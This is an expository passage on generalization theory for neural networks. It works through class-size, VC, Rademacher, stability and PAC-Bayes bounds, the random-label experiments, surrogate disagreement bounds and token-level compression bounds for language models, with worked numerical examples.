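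The guarantee depends only on the number of functions in the class. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that a small class has the same guarantee even if every function in it is very complicated. If someone chose 1,000 very large networks before seeing any data, 50,000 examples would limit all their gaps to 1.0 percentage point.

A network with one million weights, each stored as a 32-bit number, can represent at most 2 to the power of 32 million functions, because each weight has 2³² possible values. The natural logarithm of that is 32 million × 0.693, or about 22.2 million. With δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) adds about 3. If the network is trained on 50,000 examples, dividing the sum by 2n = 100,000 gives about 222, and the bound is the square root of that, about 15. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless. Bringing it below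 0.5 would take more than 44 million examples. With 50,000 examples, the bound is below 0.5 only for networks with fewer than about 1,100 weights.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves a sharper version of the bound for functions that make no training errors. A function with expected risk above ε labels all *n* examples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than exp(−εn). The union bound then limits the expected risk of every function with no training errors to (ln|F| + ln(1/δ))/n. For the list of 1,000 networks, the limit falls from 1.0 point to 0.02. For the million-weight network, it rises from 15 to about 444, because dropping the square root only helps when the number under it is below 1.

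Zhao interprets the finite-class bound to mean that a function that takes far fewer than *n* bits to describe is unlikely to match arbitrary labels on *n* examples. Specifying 50,000 labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits. The million weights hold 32 million bits, more than 190 times as many.

### VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

The count above is larger than necessary because it treats two settings of the weights as different even if they label every photograph identically. It also gives no bound for an infinite class. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved both problems by counting the ways the class can label a finite set of points.

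A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of assigning two labels to them, some function in the class produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters. For example, straight lines in the plane can separate three points that don't lie on one line in all eight ways, but they can't shatter any set of four points, so their VC dimension is 3. Once there are more points than the VC dimension, the number of labelings the class can produce grows much more slowly. A class of VC dimension 3 can label 100 points in at most 166,751 ways, out of about 10³⁰ possible labelings.

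The proof of the gap bound introduces an imaginary second training set, called a ghost sample, as a substitute for the unknown distribution. If a function's training risk is far from its expected risk, it will probably also be far from its average loss on the ghost sample. The union bound then only has to cover the labelings of 2n points. In the form that Hardt and Recht give, with probability at least 1 − δ every f in F satisfies

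R(f) − R_S(f) ≤ √( (VC(F) × ln n + ln(1/δ)) / n )

A model class with only one adjustable number can have infinite VC dimension. An example is the class of functions that output the sign of sin(*ax*), where *a* is adjustable, because a fast enough wave can match any labels on suitably placed points. For neural networks, however, VC dimension tends to grow with the number of weights. For networks whose units output only a sign, Zhao multiplies the possible patterns unit by unit and layer by layer to get at most (en)ᵖ labelings of *n* points with *p* weights, where e is about 2.718. Shattering *n* points requires 2ⁿ labelings, so *n* can be at most on the order of *p* log *p*. With a million weights, this argument rules out shattering only above about 26 million points. Even a VC dimension of one million would give a bound of about 15 for 50,000 examples, the same as before.

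A bound can be independent of the number of weights if it uses properties of the data. Suppose that every input is a vector with norm at most D, and that a linear classifier separates the two classes with margin γ, meaning that no input lies within γ of its boundary. Hardt and Recht report that the relevant VC dimension is then D²/γ², however many weights the classifier has. Theorists have derived similar bounds for neural networks from the sizes of their weights. Sterkenburg and colleagues call these bounds typically vacuous for networks that fit their training data perfectly, citing a 2019 result by Nagarajan and Kolter.

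Rademacher complexity also takes the data into account. Flip a coin for each training example to get a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1, and find the function in the class whose answers agree best with these signs. For functions that answer +1 or −1, the complexity is

Rad(F) = the average, over all coin flips, of the largest value of (1/n) × the sum of σᵢ f(xᵢ) over all f in F

It is near 0 if no function can follow random signs, and it is 1 if the class contains a match for every pattern. To bound the gap, theorists apply the same definition to the losses of the functions instead of their answers. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F then satisfies

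R(f) − R_S(f) ≤ 2 × Rad(losses of F) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

where the complexity is also averaged over training sets. The attraction is that it uses typical photographs instead of the worst possible set of points. A class with a huge VC dimension could still have a low complexity on real photographs. If a network can produce any labels on those photographs, though, some setting of the weights is wrong wherever the sign is +1 and right everywhere else. The complexity of the losses is then 1/2, and the bound is at least 100 percentage points.

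### Stability and robustness

Other bounds rely on properties of the learning method, such as how much the trained network changes when one training example changes. Hardt and Recht consider replacing one training example with a fresh one and retraining, so that only the new network has trained on the fresh example. They prove that the difference between the old and new networks' losses on that example, averaged over all examples and all random draws, exactly equals the average gap. But this average depends on the unknown distribution, so a developer can't calculate it from one training set.

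Uniform stability replaces the average with a worst case. A method has uniform stability β if swapping one example in any training set never changes the loss on any example by more than β. Kawaguchi and colleagues quote the standard bound for losses between 0 and M:

R(f_S) − R_S(f_S) ≤ 2β + (4nβ + M) × √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

This bound multiplies β by *n*, so it is useful only when β is very small. With 50,000 examples, M = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound limits the gap to 2.7 percentage points if β = 1/*n*. If swapping one example can change a loss by as much as 0.001, the limit is 110 points.

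Some methods achieve stability on the order of 1/n. Hardt and Recht prove this for methods that exactly minimize a strongly convex loss, which curves upward like a bowl in every direction as the weights change. A neural network's loss is not strongly convex. They also bound the stability of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the weights a little after each example or small batch. For convex losses, the bound on β grows with the sum of the step sizes, so the guarantee weakens as training continues. The known bound for networks is much weaker and allows only a few passes over the training data.

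Robustness bounds compare examples that lie close together. Divide all possible examples into Ω cells before seeing the data. Suppose that whenever a training example and a new example fall into the same cell, their losses differ by at most ζ(S). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|R(f_S) − R_S(f_S)| ≤ ζ(S) + M × √( (2Ω ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n )

The problem is the number of cells. With 50,000 examples, the second term passes 50 points at about 9,000 cells. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and cutting the range of just 14 of them in half already produces 16,384 cells. Larger cells would reduce the number, but they would contain very different images, so ζ(S) would be large.

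### Networks that fit random labels

By 2016 theorists knew that these bounds were loose, but they could still hope to tighten them with better mathematics. A network trained by stochastic gradient descent on natural images might reach only a small part of its model class. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this possibility in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, and their experiments prompted the paper by Kawaguchi and colleagues.

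"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" compares standard networks trained on a data set with the same networks trained, using the same settings, after every training label was replaced with a random one. The data sets were CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images in ten classes, and ImageNet, with about 1.28 million in a thousand classes. The CIFAR-10 networks had between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights. The table shows results without regularization, which covers techniques meant to keep a network from fitting its training data too closely.

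| Network and data | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 85.8% | 100.0% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three plain hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 52.4% | 100.0% | 10.5% |
| One plain hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 59.8% | 95.2% | 0.1% |

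The networks learned the random labels almost perfectly, and training took longer than with true labels by only a small constant factor. When Zhang and colleagues also replaced the images with random noise, the networks still reached zero training error.

Regularization didn't explain the difference between true and random labels. On CIFAR-10, Inception's test accuracy was 89.1% with two regularization techniques and 85.8% without them. The effect was larger on ImageNet, where removing all regularization lowered test accuracy from 77.8% to 59.8%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. The ImageNet network also fitted 91.2% of the random labels with two of the techniques on. The one exception was AlexNet, which failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10 when trained with a penalty on large weights.

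Zhang and colleagues also prove that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any labels on *n* distinct inputs of *d* numbers each. The construction uses *d* weights to turn each input into a different number and sorts the inputs by that number. Each of the *n* hidden units outputs zero up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line. The thresholds are placed so that the first input activates only the first unit, the second input activates the first two, and so on. The first unit's output weight can therefore be set to give the first input its label. The second unit's output weight can then be set to give the second input its label without changing the output for the first, and the remaining weights can be set in the same way, in order. For the CIFAR-10 training set, this takes about 103,000 weights, roughly a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception network.

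These results show that a bound is too loose to be useful if it has the same value for true and random labels. If labels are drawn at random from ten classes, every function has an expected risk of 90%. A network that fits them perfectly therefore has a gap of 90 points, and this happens for practically every training set, so a valid bound must be at least 90 points for random labels. A bound that depends only on the model class, the number of examples and δ has the same value for true labels, even though Inception's gap on them was only about 14 points.

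The finite-class and VC bounds have the same value for true and random labels. Rademacher complexity also depends on the images, but these are the same in both cases, and a class that can fit any labels has the highest possible complexity. Uniform stability also has the same value in both cases, because it is a worst case over all training sets, including randomly labeled ones. This argument doesn't apply to the robustness bound, because ζ(S) can depend on the labels, but that bound still requires far too many cells.

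The experiments also rule out the possibility that training reaches only a small part of the class. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that if the functions within reach formed a small class, uniform convergence would hold for them, and their training risk would be close to their expected risk. With random labels the expected risk is 90%, so the training risk would have to be high too, but it was zero.

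### A small class is sufficient but not necessary

Kawaguchi and colleagues reply that these results contradict no theorem. An upper bound has the form "if the class is small, then the gap is small", which implies nothing about large classes. Bounds based on stability and robustness have the same form. Small class size, stability and robustness are each sufficient for a small gap, but none is necessary.

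Other theorems, called lower bounds, seem to show that a large class must have a large gap. They work by constructing a bad distribution. Suppose a network can fit any labeling of some set of 100,000 images, each image's label is fixed in advance by a coin flip, and examples are drawn uniformly from the set with replacement. A training set of 50,000 draws will miss about 61% of the images. The network can fit every training label but can only guess on the images it missed, so its training risk is zero and its expected risk is about 30%. No method that relies only on the training data could do better here. But the theorem only shows that such a distribution exists. It doesn't show that the gap must be large for photographs of cats and dogs, whose labels depend on what is in the image.

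Kawaguchi and colleagues point out that when theorists prove a small model class is "necessary", they usually mean necessary for a set of problems, often because of the worst one in the set. A practitioner has only one problem, and it may be easy even if the set as a whole is hard. Computer scientists often see this when a method with a terrible worst case runs well in practice.

For a fixed distribution and training set S, the gap depends only on the function that the learning method outputs. Kawaguchi and colleagues use this to show how little the size of the model class and the stability of the method matter. Let f* be any function with a small gap on S. A method could search an enormous class that includes f*, output f* when it receives S, and output very different functions for all other training sets. The method could be arbitrarily unstable, but its gap on S would still be small.

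They illustrate the point with a theorem about linear models, which multiply each feature of an example by a weight and add up the results. The theorem assumes that the model has more weights than training examples, that the training examples are linearly independent, and that the weights can change in at least one direction without affecting the prediction on any training or test example. The model can then fit any training labels. If some weights predict every training and test label correctly, so do other weights that are arbitrarily large and arbitrarily far from them.

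A model with three weights shows why. The only training example has features (1, 0, 0) and correct value 2, and the only test example has features (0, 1, 0) and correct value 3.

| Weights | Prediction for the training example | Prediction for the test example |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 3, 0) | 2 | 3 |
| (2, 3, 1,000,000) | 2 | 3 |
| (2, −50, 0) | 2 | −50 |

The third feature is zero in both examples, so the third weight can take any value without affecting a prediction. The model in the second row is therefore as good as the first on these data, despite its enormous weight. The third row illustrates the opposite case. Hardt and Recht observe that, with enough weights, some settings of the same kind of model fit the training data perfectly but give arbitrary answers on the test data. All three models belong to the same class and have zero training risk, so we can't use either property to tell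 a good model from a bad one.

But the theorem is about fixed training and test examples, not the expected risk. If new examples sometimes had a nonzero third feature, the model in the second row would make huge errors on them. For the expected risk, Kawaguchi and colleagues rely on the argument about f*.

### Why the reply gives no bound

Their reply is correct and removes the apparent contradiction. But a developer can't use it to calculate the gap, because the gap depends partly on the unknown distribution. The argument about f* has the same limitation, since choosing f* requires knowing which functions have small gaps.

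The size of the class therefore affects how strongly a low training error supports a low expected risk, even though it has no effect on the gap of a given function. Similarly, a fund manager's skill doesn't depend on how many other managers were considered, but an investor has good reason to trust the manager's record less if someone picked it as the best of 10,000. Zero training errors are strong evidence of a low expected risk if the network came from a list of 1,000, but very weak evidence if it came from a class that can fit any labels.

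According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, a model class guarantees uniform convergence for every distribution if and only if its capacity is limited. A class without limited capacity can still have a small gap in a particular case, because a large class may suit some distributions very well. Kawaguchi and colleagues accept that the traditional bounds are as tight as possible given the generic information they use. A developer who wants a tighter bound has to use more information, such as results on held-out data or facts about the trained network.

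The reply also doesn't explain why training on real images finds good functions when so many bad ones fit equally well. A popular answer is that stochastic gradient descent tends to find simple functions. Theorists can prove a version of this for linear models with squared loss. If the weights start at zero, the method converges to the weights that fit the data with the smallest norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. But a smaller norm doesn't reliably mean a smaller test error. Zhang and colleagues fitted such a model to handwritten digits from MNIST and got a test error of 1.2%. When they preprocessed the images, the error fell to 0.6%, but the norm rose from about 220 to 390. In the example with three weights, the smallest-norm weights that fit the training data are (2, 0, 0), and they predict 0 for the test example instead of 3.

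Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual function to a small gap the way uniform convergence does for a small class. They doubt that a robust one exists, because simplicity depends on the description language. A function with a short description in one language can have a long one in another. In their view, a preference for simple functions works only if the data suit it, which is a substantive assumption that needs its own defense. Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds are valid without that assumption, but they are small only if the trained network is simple by a standard chosen before training.

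## How can the training data alone bound the gap?

The training data alone can bound a large network's gap if the bound depends on how much information the trained network contains rather than on how many networks are in the class. For image classifiers, this approach has guaranteed error rates well below that of random guessing. However, these guarantees nearly always apply to a compressed or randomized network instead of the one in use, and a held-out test set usually gives a tighter guarantee.

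### Charging each network for its own description

The finite-class bound divides the failure probability δ equally among all the functions in the class, but the union bound doesn't require equal shares. Before seeing the data, the developer can give each function f a weight P(f), with all the weights adding up to at most 1, and let the bound for f fail with probability P(f) × δ. The failure probabilities still add up to at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f then satisfies

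R(f) − R_S(f) ≤ √( (ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, derive bounds of this kind, known as Occam bounds. The weights form a prior, but they don't have to express anyone's beliefs. The bound holds for any weights fixed before the data are seen, though a poor choice makes it loose.

File sizes are a convenient source of weights. Suppose the developer fixes a file format in which no complete file is the beginning of another. If someone writes bits by flipping a coin, a particular file of L bits appears with probability 2⁻ᴸ. No two files can both appear, so these probabilities add up to at most 1 and can serve as the prior. Since ln(1/2⁻ᴸ) is 0.693 × L, the gap bound becomes

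R(f) − R_S(f) ≤ √( (0.693 L + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

Suppose the developer has 50,000 training examples, sets δ = 0.05, and wants a gap of at most 10 percentage points. Squaring 0.1 and multiplying by 2n = 100,000 gives 1,000. Subtracting ln(1/δ), about 3, leaves 997, and dividing by 0.693 gives about 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes. The whole network has to fit in the space of a long sentence of plain text. Other targets work out as follows:

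| Gap bound | Longest description |
|---|---|
| 50 points | 4,500 bytes |
| 20 points | 720 bytes |
| 10 points | 180 bytes |
| 5 points | 45 bytes |
| 1 point | 10 bits |

A network that makes no training errors can be larger, about 900 bytes for a gap of 10 points, because the sharper bound without the square root applies.

A million 32-bit weights take 4 million bytes, so a developer who wants the 10-point bound has to compress such a network more than 20,000-fold. This is easier than it sounds because only information that depends on the training data counts toward the compressed size. The program that unpacks the file doesn't count if the developer fixes it in advance. The random starting weights don't count either, because the program can regenerate them from a fixed seed.

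One method exploits this by training only a few hundred numbers. Changing any one of them moves all the network's weights at once along a random direction, also fixed in advance. The developer then rounds these numbers to a few levels and gives the most common levels the shortest codes. Compression usually raises the training error, so the developer looks for the file size that minimizes the sum of training risk and gap bound. Trying many sizes doesn't invalidate the bound, because it holds for every file at once.

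Unlike a class-size bound, a description-length bound can differ between true and random labels. Reproducing 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes 166,000 bits, which gives a gap bound of 107 percentage points. That bound is vacuous, as it should be for random labels. A network trained on true labels may compress much further, because those labels follow from the images' content.

### Randomized networks and PAC-Bayes bounds

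A file has to store each of a network's weights at some definite precision, even though small changes to the weights often don't change the network's predictions. PAC-Bayes bounds use this insensitivity by certifying a randomized network, which draws a fresh set of weights from a probability distribution Q before each prediction.

The developer fixes a prior P, a distribution over networks, before seeing the data, and picks Q, the posterior, afterward. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but Q doesn't have to follow from P by Bayes' rule. With probability at least 1 − δ, every possible Q satisfies

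average of R(f) under Q ≤ average of R_S(f) under Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) )

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q(f)/P(f)) over networks f drawn from Q. It is zero when Q equals P, and it grows as Q concentrates on networks that were unlikely under P. If Q always produces the same network f, the divergence equals ln(1/P(f)), as in the Occam bound. The formula is then slightly looser than the Occam bound because of the extra ln(2√n), which is about 9 bits for 50,000 examples.

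The proof, which Foong and colleagues reproduce in a more general form, has four steps:

1. For a network fixed before the data, let φ(f) be 2n times the square of its gap. The average of exp(φ(f)) over possible training sets is at most 2√n, so this also holds after averaging over networks drawn from P.
2. By Markov's inequality, the average of exp(φ(f)) under P is at most 2√n/δ for all but a share δ of training sets.
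3. For any Q, a standard inequality limits the average of φ(f) under Q to KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average in step 2.
4. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares. Dividing by 2n and taking the square root therefore gives the bound.

Step 2 involves only P, so a single event covers every Q. The developer can use all the training data to search for the Q with the lowest bound, and the search adds no penalty to the bound.

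A random weight adds less to the KL term when it can be less precise. Suppose a weight's prior is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training moves its mean to 1. If the weight must be accurate to within about 0.001, its posterior has a standard deviation of 0.001 and it adds 6.9 to the KL term. If 0.1 is precise enough, it adds only 2.3. A weight that doesn't affect the network's output can keep its prior distribution and add nothing. For a gap bound of 10 points with 50,000 examples, the KL term can be at most 991. In a network with a million weights, that is an average of only about 0.001 per weight, so most weights have to stay nearly as uncertain as they were before training.

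Most published PAC-Bayes results use a tighter version without the square root. It tightens further when the training error is low, much as binomial limits do for held-out data.

### Rebuilding a network from a few examples

Some learning methods produce a model that depends on only a small part of the training data. A support vector machine, for example, would draw the same boundary if it were trained on only the examples nearest to that boundary. Sample compression treats these few examples as a description of the model.

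Suppose a fixed procedure can rebuild the model f from *k* of its *n* training examples. If the developer had picked those *k* in advance, the other n − k would be an ordinary test set. But the learning method picked them after looking at everything, so the union bound has to cover every set it could have picked. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose *k* examples from *n*, the bound is

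R(f) ≤ error on the other n − k examples + √( (ln C(n, k) + ln(π²(k+1)²/6) + ln(1/δ)) / (2(n − k)) )

The middle term is needed because *k* is not known in advance. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 3.2 points for a model rebuilt from 10 examples, 8.6 points for 100, and 22.4 points for 1,000. If the developer instead trained on 100 examples chosen at random and tested on the rest, the margin would be 0.5 points.

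Networks normally use all their training data, so producing one that can be recreated from only part of the data takes a special training method. The Pick-To-Learn algorithm trains on a small set, finds the remaining example that the network handles worst, adds it to the set, and repeats. Anyone with the final set can run the same training and get the same network.

### From handwritten digits to ImageNet

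*Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) began the modern results by reviving a 2001 idea of Langford and Caruana. Dziugaite and Roy trained networks in the usual way to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, using 55,000 images from MNIST. They then put a bell curve around each weight and adjusted the centers and widths to minimize a PAC-Bayes bound on the error of a randomized network, whose weights are drawn from those curves. For a network with about 471,000 weights, the bound was 16.1% and the test error was 3.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The bounds for five other designs, with up to 2.4 million weights, were between 17% and 22.3%. With random labels, the bound rose to 135%.

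Zhou et al. (2019), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, combined a bound based on a network's compressed size with ready-made compression software. They certified an error of at most 46% for a small network that recognized all ten digits. Their 96.5% bound on ImageNet was the first non-vacuous guarantee for a realistic network on that dataset, but it was weak, since guessing gives an error of 99.9%. They also found that networks that overfitted more needed more bits to describe.

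Later work lowered these numbers mostly by improving the prior. In 2021, María Pérez-Ortiz and three co-authors trained randomized networks by minimizing PAC-Bayes bounds directly. For their best results, they learned the prior from part of the training set and computed the bound on the rest. The prior is then independent of the examples used to compute the bound, as the proof requires, while the posterior can still use all the data. In 2022, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues combined compression with the few-random-directions method and reported bounds with and without a prior learned from data.

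| Work | Certified network | Bound, prior fixed without the training data | Bound, prior learned from part of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy, 2017 | Randomized | MNIST, two groups: 16.1% | |
| Zhou et al., 2019 | Compressed | MNIST: 46%; ImageNet: 96.5% | |
| Pérez-Ortiz and co-authors, 2021 | Randomized | MNIST: about 22% | MNIST: 1.5%; CIFAR-10: about 17% |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2022 | Compressed | MNIST: 11.6%; CIFAR-10: 58.2%; ImageNet: 93.5% | MNIST: 1.4%; CIFAR-10: 16.6%; ImageNet: 40.9% |

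The impressive bounds in the last column measure something different from those in the second-to-last column. Once a network has learned from half the training set, the other half is held-out data for that network. If the posterior equals the prior, the PAC-Bayes bound is a test-set bound with a small extra term. The second-to-last column shows the bounds without such a split, and they are weak on ImageNet.

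### The certified network and the network in use

*Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) states the main objection to compression bounds, that they cover the compressed network and not the one that training found. Bounds for randomized networks have the same limitation. In Dziugaite and Roy's experiment, the 16.1% bound covered the randomized network but not the original one, which had a test error of 1.8%, about half that of the randomized network.

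Tan and colleagues instead offer a bound for the original network. They model the path of the weights during training as a type of random motion, so the guarantee depends on how well this model describes real training. A developer could also deploy the certified network and accept a higher error rate.

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, have a more general reply. They certify a surrogate model h by any of the methods above, and then measure how often it disagrees with the target model f, the one in use. Whenever f gives a wrong answer, either h gives the same wrong answer or the two disagree. Therefore

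R(f) ≤ R(h) + P[ f and h give different answers ]

Checking whether two answers differ requires no labels, so the developer runs both models on unlabeled examples that had no influence on either, counts the disagreements, and bounds the second term with a binomial limit. The argument holds regardless of the target's size, design or training.

Bazinet and colleagues tested this on two image classifiers, a small convolutional network for MNIST and an 18-layer network, ResNet18, for CIFAR-10. They set aside a fifth of the available training images for measuring disagreement. The target networks had test errors of 0.5% on MNIST and 5.8% on CIFAR-10, and the bounds held at the 99% confidence level:

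| How the surrogate was certified | Bound for the MNIST target | Bound for the CIFAR-10 target |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a random subset, tested on the rest | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Model compression | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Pick-To-Learn | 3.9% | 57.1% |
| Best of the other methods for selecting examples | 21.5% | 81.7% |

For comparison, a bound based on the size of the CIFAR-10 network's weights came to about 4 × 10²¹ percent.

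Bazinet and colleagues acknowledge that the surrogate with an ordinary held-out test gives the lowest bounds. The compression and PAC-Bayes surrogates began as networks already trained on 20% to 70% of the training data. The compressed part then took up only about 30 to 40 bytes, and on CIFAR-10 it improved the network little or not at all.

The bound for a target is loose when the target is much more accurate than its surrogate. On CIFAR-10, the compressed surrogate had a test error of 15.0% and the target had 5.8%, so they disagreed on at least 9.1% of images. The formula adds the full disagreement rate to the surrogate's risk, even though the target was right on most of the images where they disagreed. The bound for the target therefore could not have been much below 24%, however tight the surrogate's own bound was. Even a perfect target would get a bound of at least twice the surrogate's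 risk.

Bazinet and colleagues also certified two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, trained to classify Amazon product reviews as positive or negative. They trained the surrogates partly to copy the targets' answers on the unlabeled reviews. This reduces disagreement between the surrogates and the targets, but the bound then includes a penalty for the surrogate's description twice, once for each data set. On a loss with a maximum of 0.18, the bounds were 0.059 for DistilBERT and 0.152 for GPT-2, while the test losses were about 0.01.

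The most practical use of the method may be comparing two versions of one model. Developers often quantize a model, storing its weights with fewer bits to make it faster. On the review task, the disagreement bound for some 4-bit versions was about 2%. The error rate of such a version is therefore at most about 2 percentage points above the original's, even if neither model has a useful bound of its own.

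### A dispute about an unmodified network

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, Than and Phan (2025) report bounds that need no surrogate. They divide the space of images into 200 cells and count the training images in each. The bound is the training error plus a margin computed from these counts. For 30 networks trained on ImageNet, with up to 645 million weights, the bounds on the error ranged from 30% to 56%.

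Bazinet and colleagues call this guarantee vacuous. For their own targets, it bounded the error at 86.6% on MNIST and 90.6% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing is wrong 90% of the time. They also objected that an earlier version chose the cells by clustering the training images, which violates the theorem's conditions. Than and Phan now require cells that are independent of the training set. Sample size explains most of the remaining difference. The margin shrinks as the number of training images grows, and ImageNet has over 20 times as many as either MNIST or CIFAR-10.

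More seriously, the bound can't be valid for a network evaluated on its own training data. Its margin depends on the images and not on the network. With cells placed at random among the images, it adds the same 36.7 points to the training error of all 30 networks. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet with random labels and reached a training error of 4.8%. The formula would bound that network's expected risk at about 41%, although the true value is 99.9%. The proof wrongly treats the training images in each cell as fresh draws once the network is known, even though training selected the network to do well on them. The proof would work for images not used in training, but a plain test-set bound is far tighter for those.

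### What do these bounds add to a test set?

Surrogates add little to the guarantee when labeled data are plentiful. Bazinet and colleagues measured disagreement on images from labeled collections, so a developer could instead use the labels to test the target model directly. If its error rates matched those on the test set, the binomial limits at 99% confidence would be about 0.7% for MNIST and 6.4% for CIFAR-10, compared with 1.8% and 17.4% for the best surrogates. The surrogate method is therefore useful mainly when unlabeled examples are plentiful and labels are expensive.

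The PAC-Bayes surrogates also show that the best results are close to being held-out tests. Their KL terms averaged 4.7 on MNIST and 1.6 on CIFAR-10. A bound for choosing among *k* candidates on held-out data has ln *k* in place of the KL term, so these values correspond to choosing among about 108 and 5 candidates. Nearly all the learning took place before training used the data on which the bound was computed.

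The case for training-data bounds is stronger when data are scarce, because every example held out for testing is one fewer for training. Foong and colleagues studied this with artificial tasks in which a classifier learned from 30 to 60 examples to sort points on a line into two classes. To give each method its best chance, they used 80,000 practice tasks to optimize the learning method, the prior and the form of the PAC-Bayes bound. They then compared the average bounds on 1,024 new tasks.

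The best PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly tighter than the Chernoff test-set bound, a common approximation to the binomial limit, but looser than the exact binomial limit. The difference between the two test-set bounds matters at this scale. With one error on 18 test examples, the Chernoff bound at 90% confidence is about 24% and the binomial limit about 20%. Foong and colleagues also proved that when the posterior equals the prior, the standard PAC-Bayes argument gives at best the Chernoff bound, which is looser than the binomial limit. Better optimization can't remove this disadvantage.

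The tightest guarantee came from training a classifier on 40% of the examples and testing it on the other 60%, but that classifier's true error was roughly double that of the PAC-Bayes classifier that used 40% for its prior. So a developer with 30 examples has to choose between lower guaranteed error and lower actual error. Retraining on all 30 after the test doesn't avoid the choice, because the test-set bound covers only the classifier that was tested.

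## What has been certified for language models?

Researchers have certified language models with billions of weights, but only for their average loss on the next token or their accuracy at a single task. The certified model is usually either compressed or an existing model with a very small modification. Most of the proofs use the compression bound, which assumes that the examples are independent and the loss has an upper limit, but neither is true in ordinary language modeling.

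### Dependent tokens and unlimited losses

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its log loss on a token, measured in nats, is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, its loss is about 0.7 nats. With a vocabulary of V = 50,000 tokens, uniform guessing has a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8 nats.

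Confident mistakes can produce much larger losses. The loss is 27.6 nats if p is one in a trillion, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply because it requires a bounded loss. A few very large losses could dominate the expected risk without ever occurring in the training data.

The usual remedy is smoothing, which mixes the model's predictions with uniform guessing:

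smoothed probability = (1 − α) × p + α/V

With α = 0.1 and V = 50,000, every token gets a probability of at least one in 500,000, so the loss can't exceed 13.1 nats. Smoothing raises the loss on any token by at most 0.11 nats. The guarantee covers only the smoothed model, because the original could still have a very large loss on rare tokens.

The simplest way to deal with dependence is to treat each document as one example and assume that the documents are independent. But there are far fewer documents than tokens. Suppose a model has one billion weights, stored in 4 bits each, and its training text has 20 billion tokens in 20 million documents. The compression bound on the gap is then more than 100 nats, which is useless.

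In 2024 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues, who had earlier certified compressed image classifiers, obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for language models by treating each document as one sample. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) report in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* that the models had to be compressed more than 100-fold, which severely reduced their performance.

Later that year, Lotfi and colleagues found a way to count tokens instead. They define each training token's expected loss as the average loss over all the tokens that could have followed the same earlier text, weighted by their true probabilities. Given that text, the difference between the expected and actual loss has mean zero, however strongly the tokens depend on each other. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which also justifies progressive validation, therefore applies with every token as an example.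 For the model with one billion weights, the bound on the gap falls to about 3.5 nats.

This changes what the bound covers. For a training text of D tokens, the certified quantity is

(1/D) × the sum of the expected losses on each token, given the actual tokens before it

The contexts come from the training text, and only the next token varies. A model that predicted well in these contexts and badly in all others could satisfy the bound. Finzi and colleagues find it intuitive that good predictions in the training contexts should carry over to whole new sequences, but acknowledge that the connection is not fully understood.

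Duplicate documents invalidate progressive validation but not a token-level bound, which takes the earlier text as given. However, the rest of a copied document is almost certain after its first few words, so the guarantee for that document mostly concerns text the model has already seen.

### A bound for compute-optimal models

Finzi and colleagues tightened the token-level bound and studied how it changes as models grow. They considered compute-optimal training, which divides a computing budget between model size and training text to minimize loss. Scaling laws, formulas fitted to the losses of many models, suggest using about 20 training tokens per weight, whatever the model's size.

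Suppose a model h has N weights and D training tokens, and a developer quantizes the weights to b bits each. The bound depends on the number of bits per training token, converted to nats:

C = (N/D) × b × ln 2 + a negligible term that depends on δ

The main result, Theorem 3.4, states that some smoothed version of the quantized model satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected loss ≤ training loss of h + C ln V + √(2C) + Σ√C + quantization gap

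The expected loss on the left is the token-level one. Σ measures how widely the losses vary, and the quantization gap is the amount by which rounding the weights raises the training loss. Finzi and colleagues illustrate the terms with V = 50,000, 3 bits per weight and 20 tokens per weight, which makes C about 1/9:

| Term | Source | Size in the example | As models grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| C ln V | Length of the description | 1.2 nats | Stays the same |
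| √(2C) | Smoothing | 0.5 nats | Stays the same |
| Σ√C | Variation in the loss | 0.03 nats | Shrinks toward a positive limit |
| Quantization gap | Rounding the weights | 0.1 nats | Shrinks |

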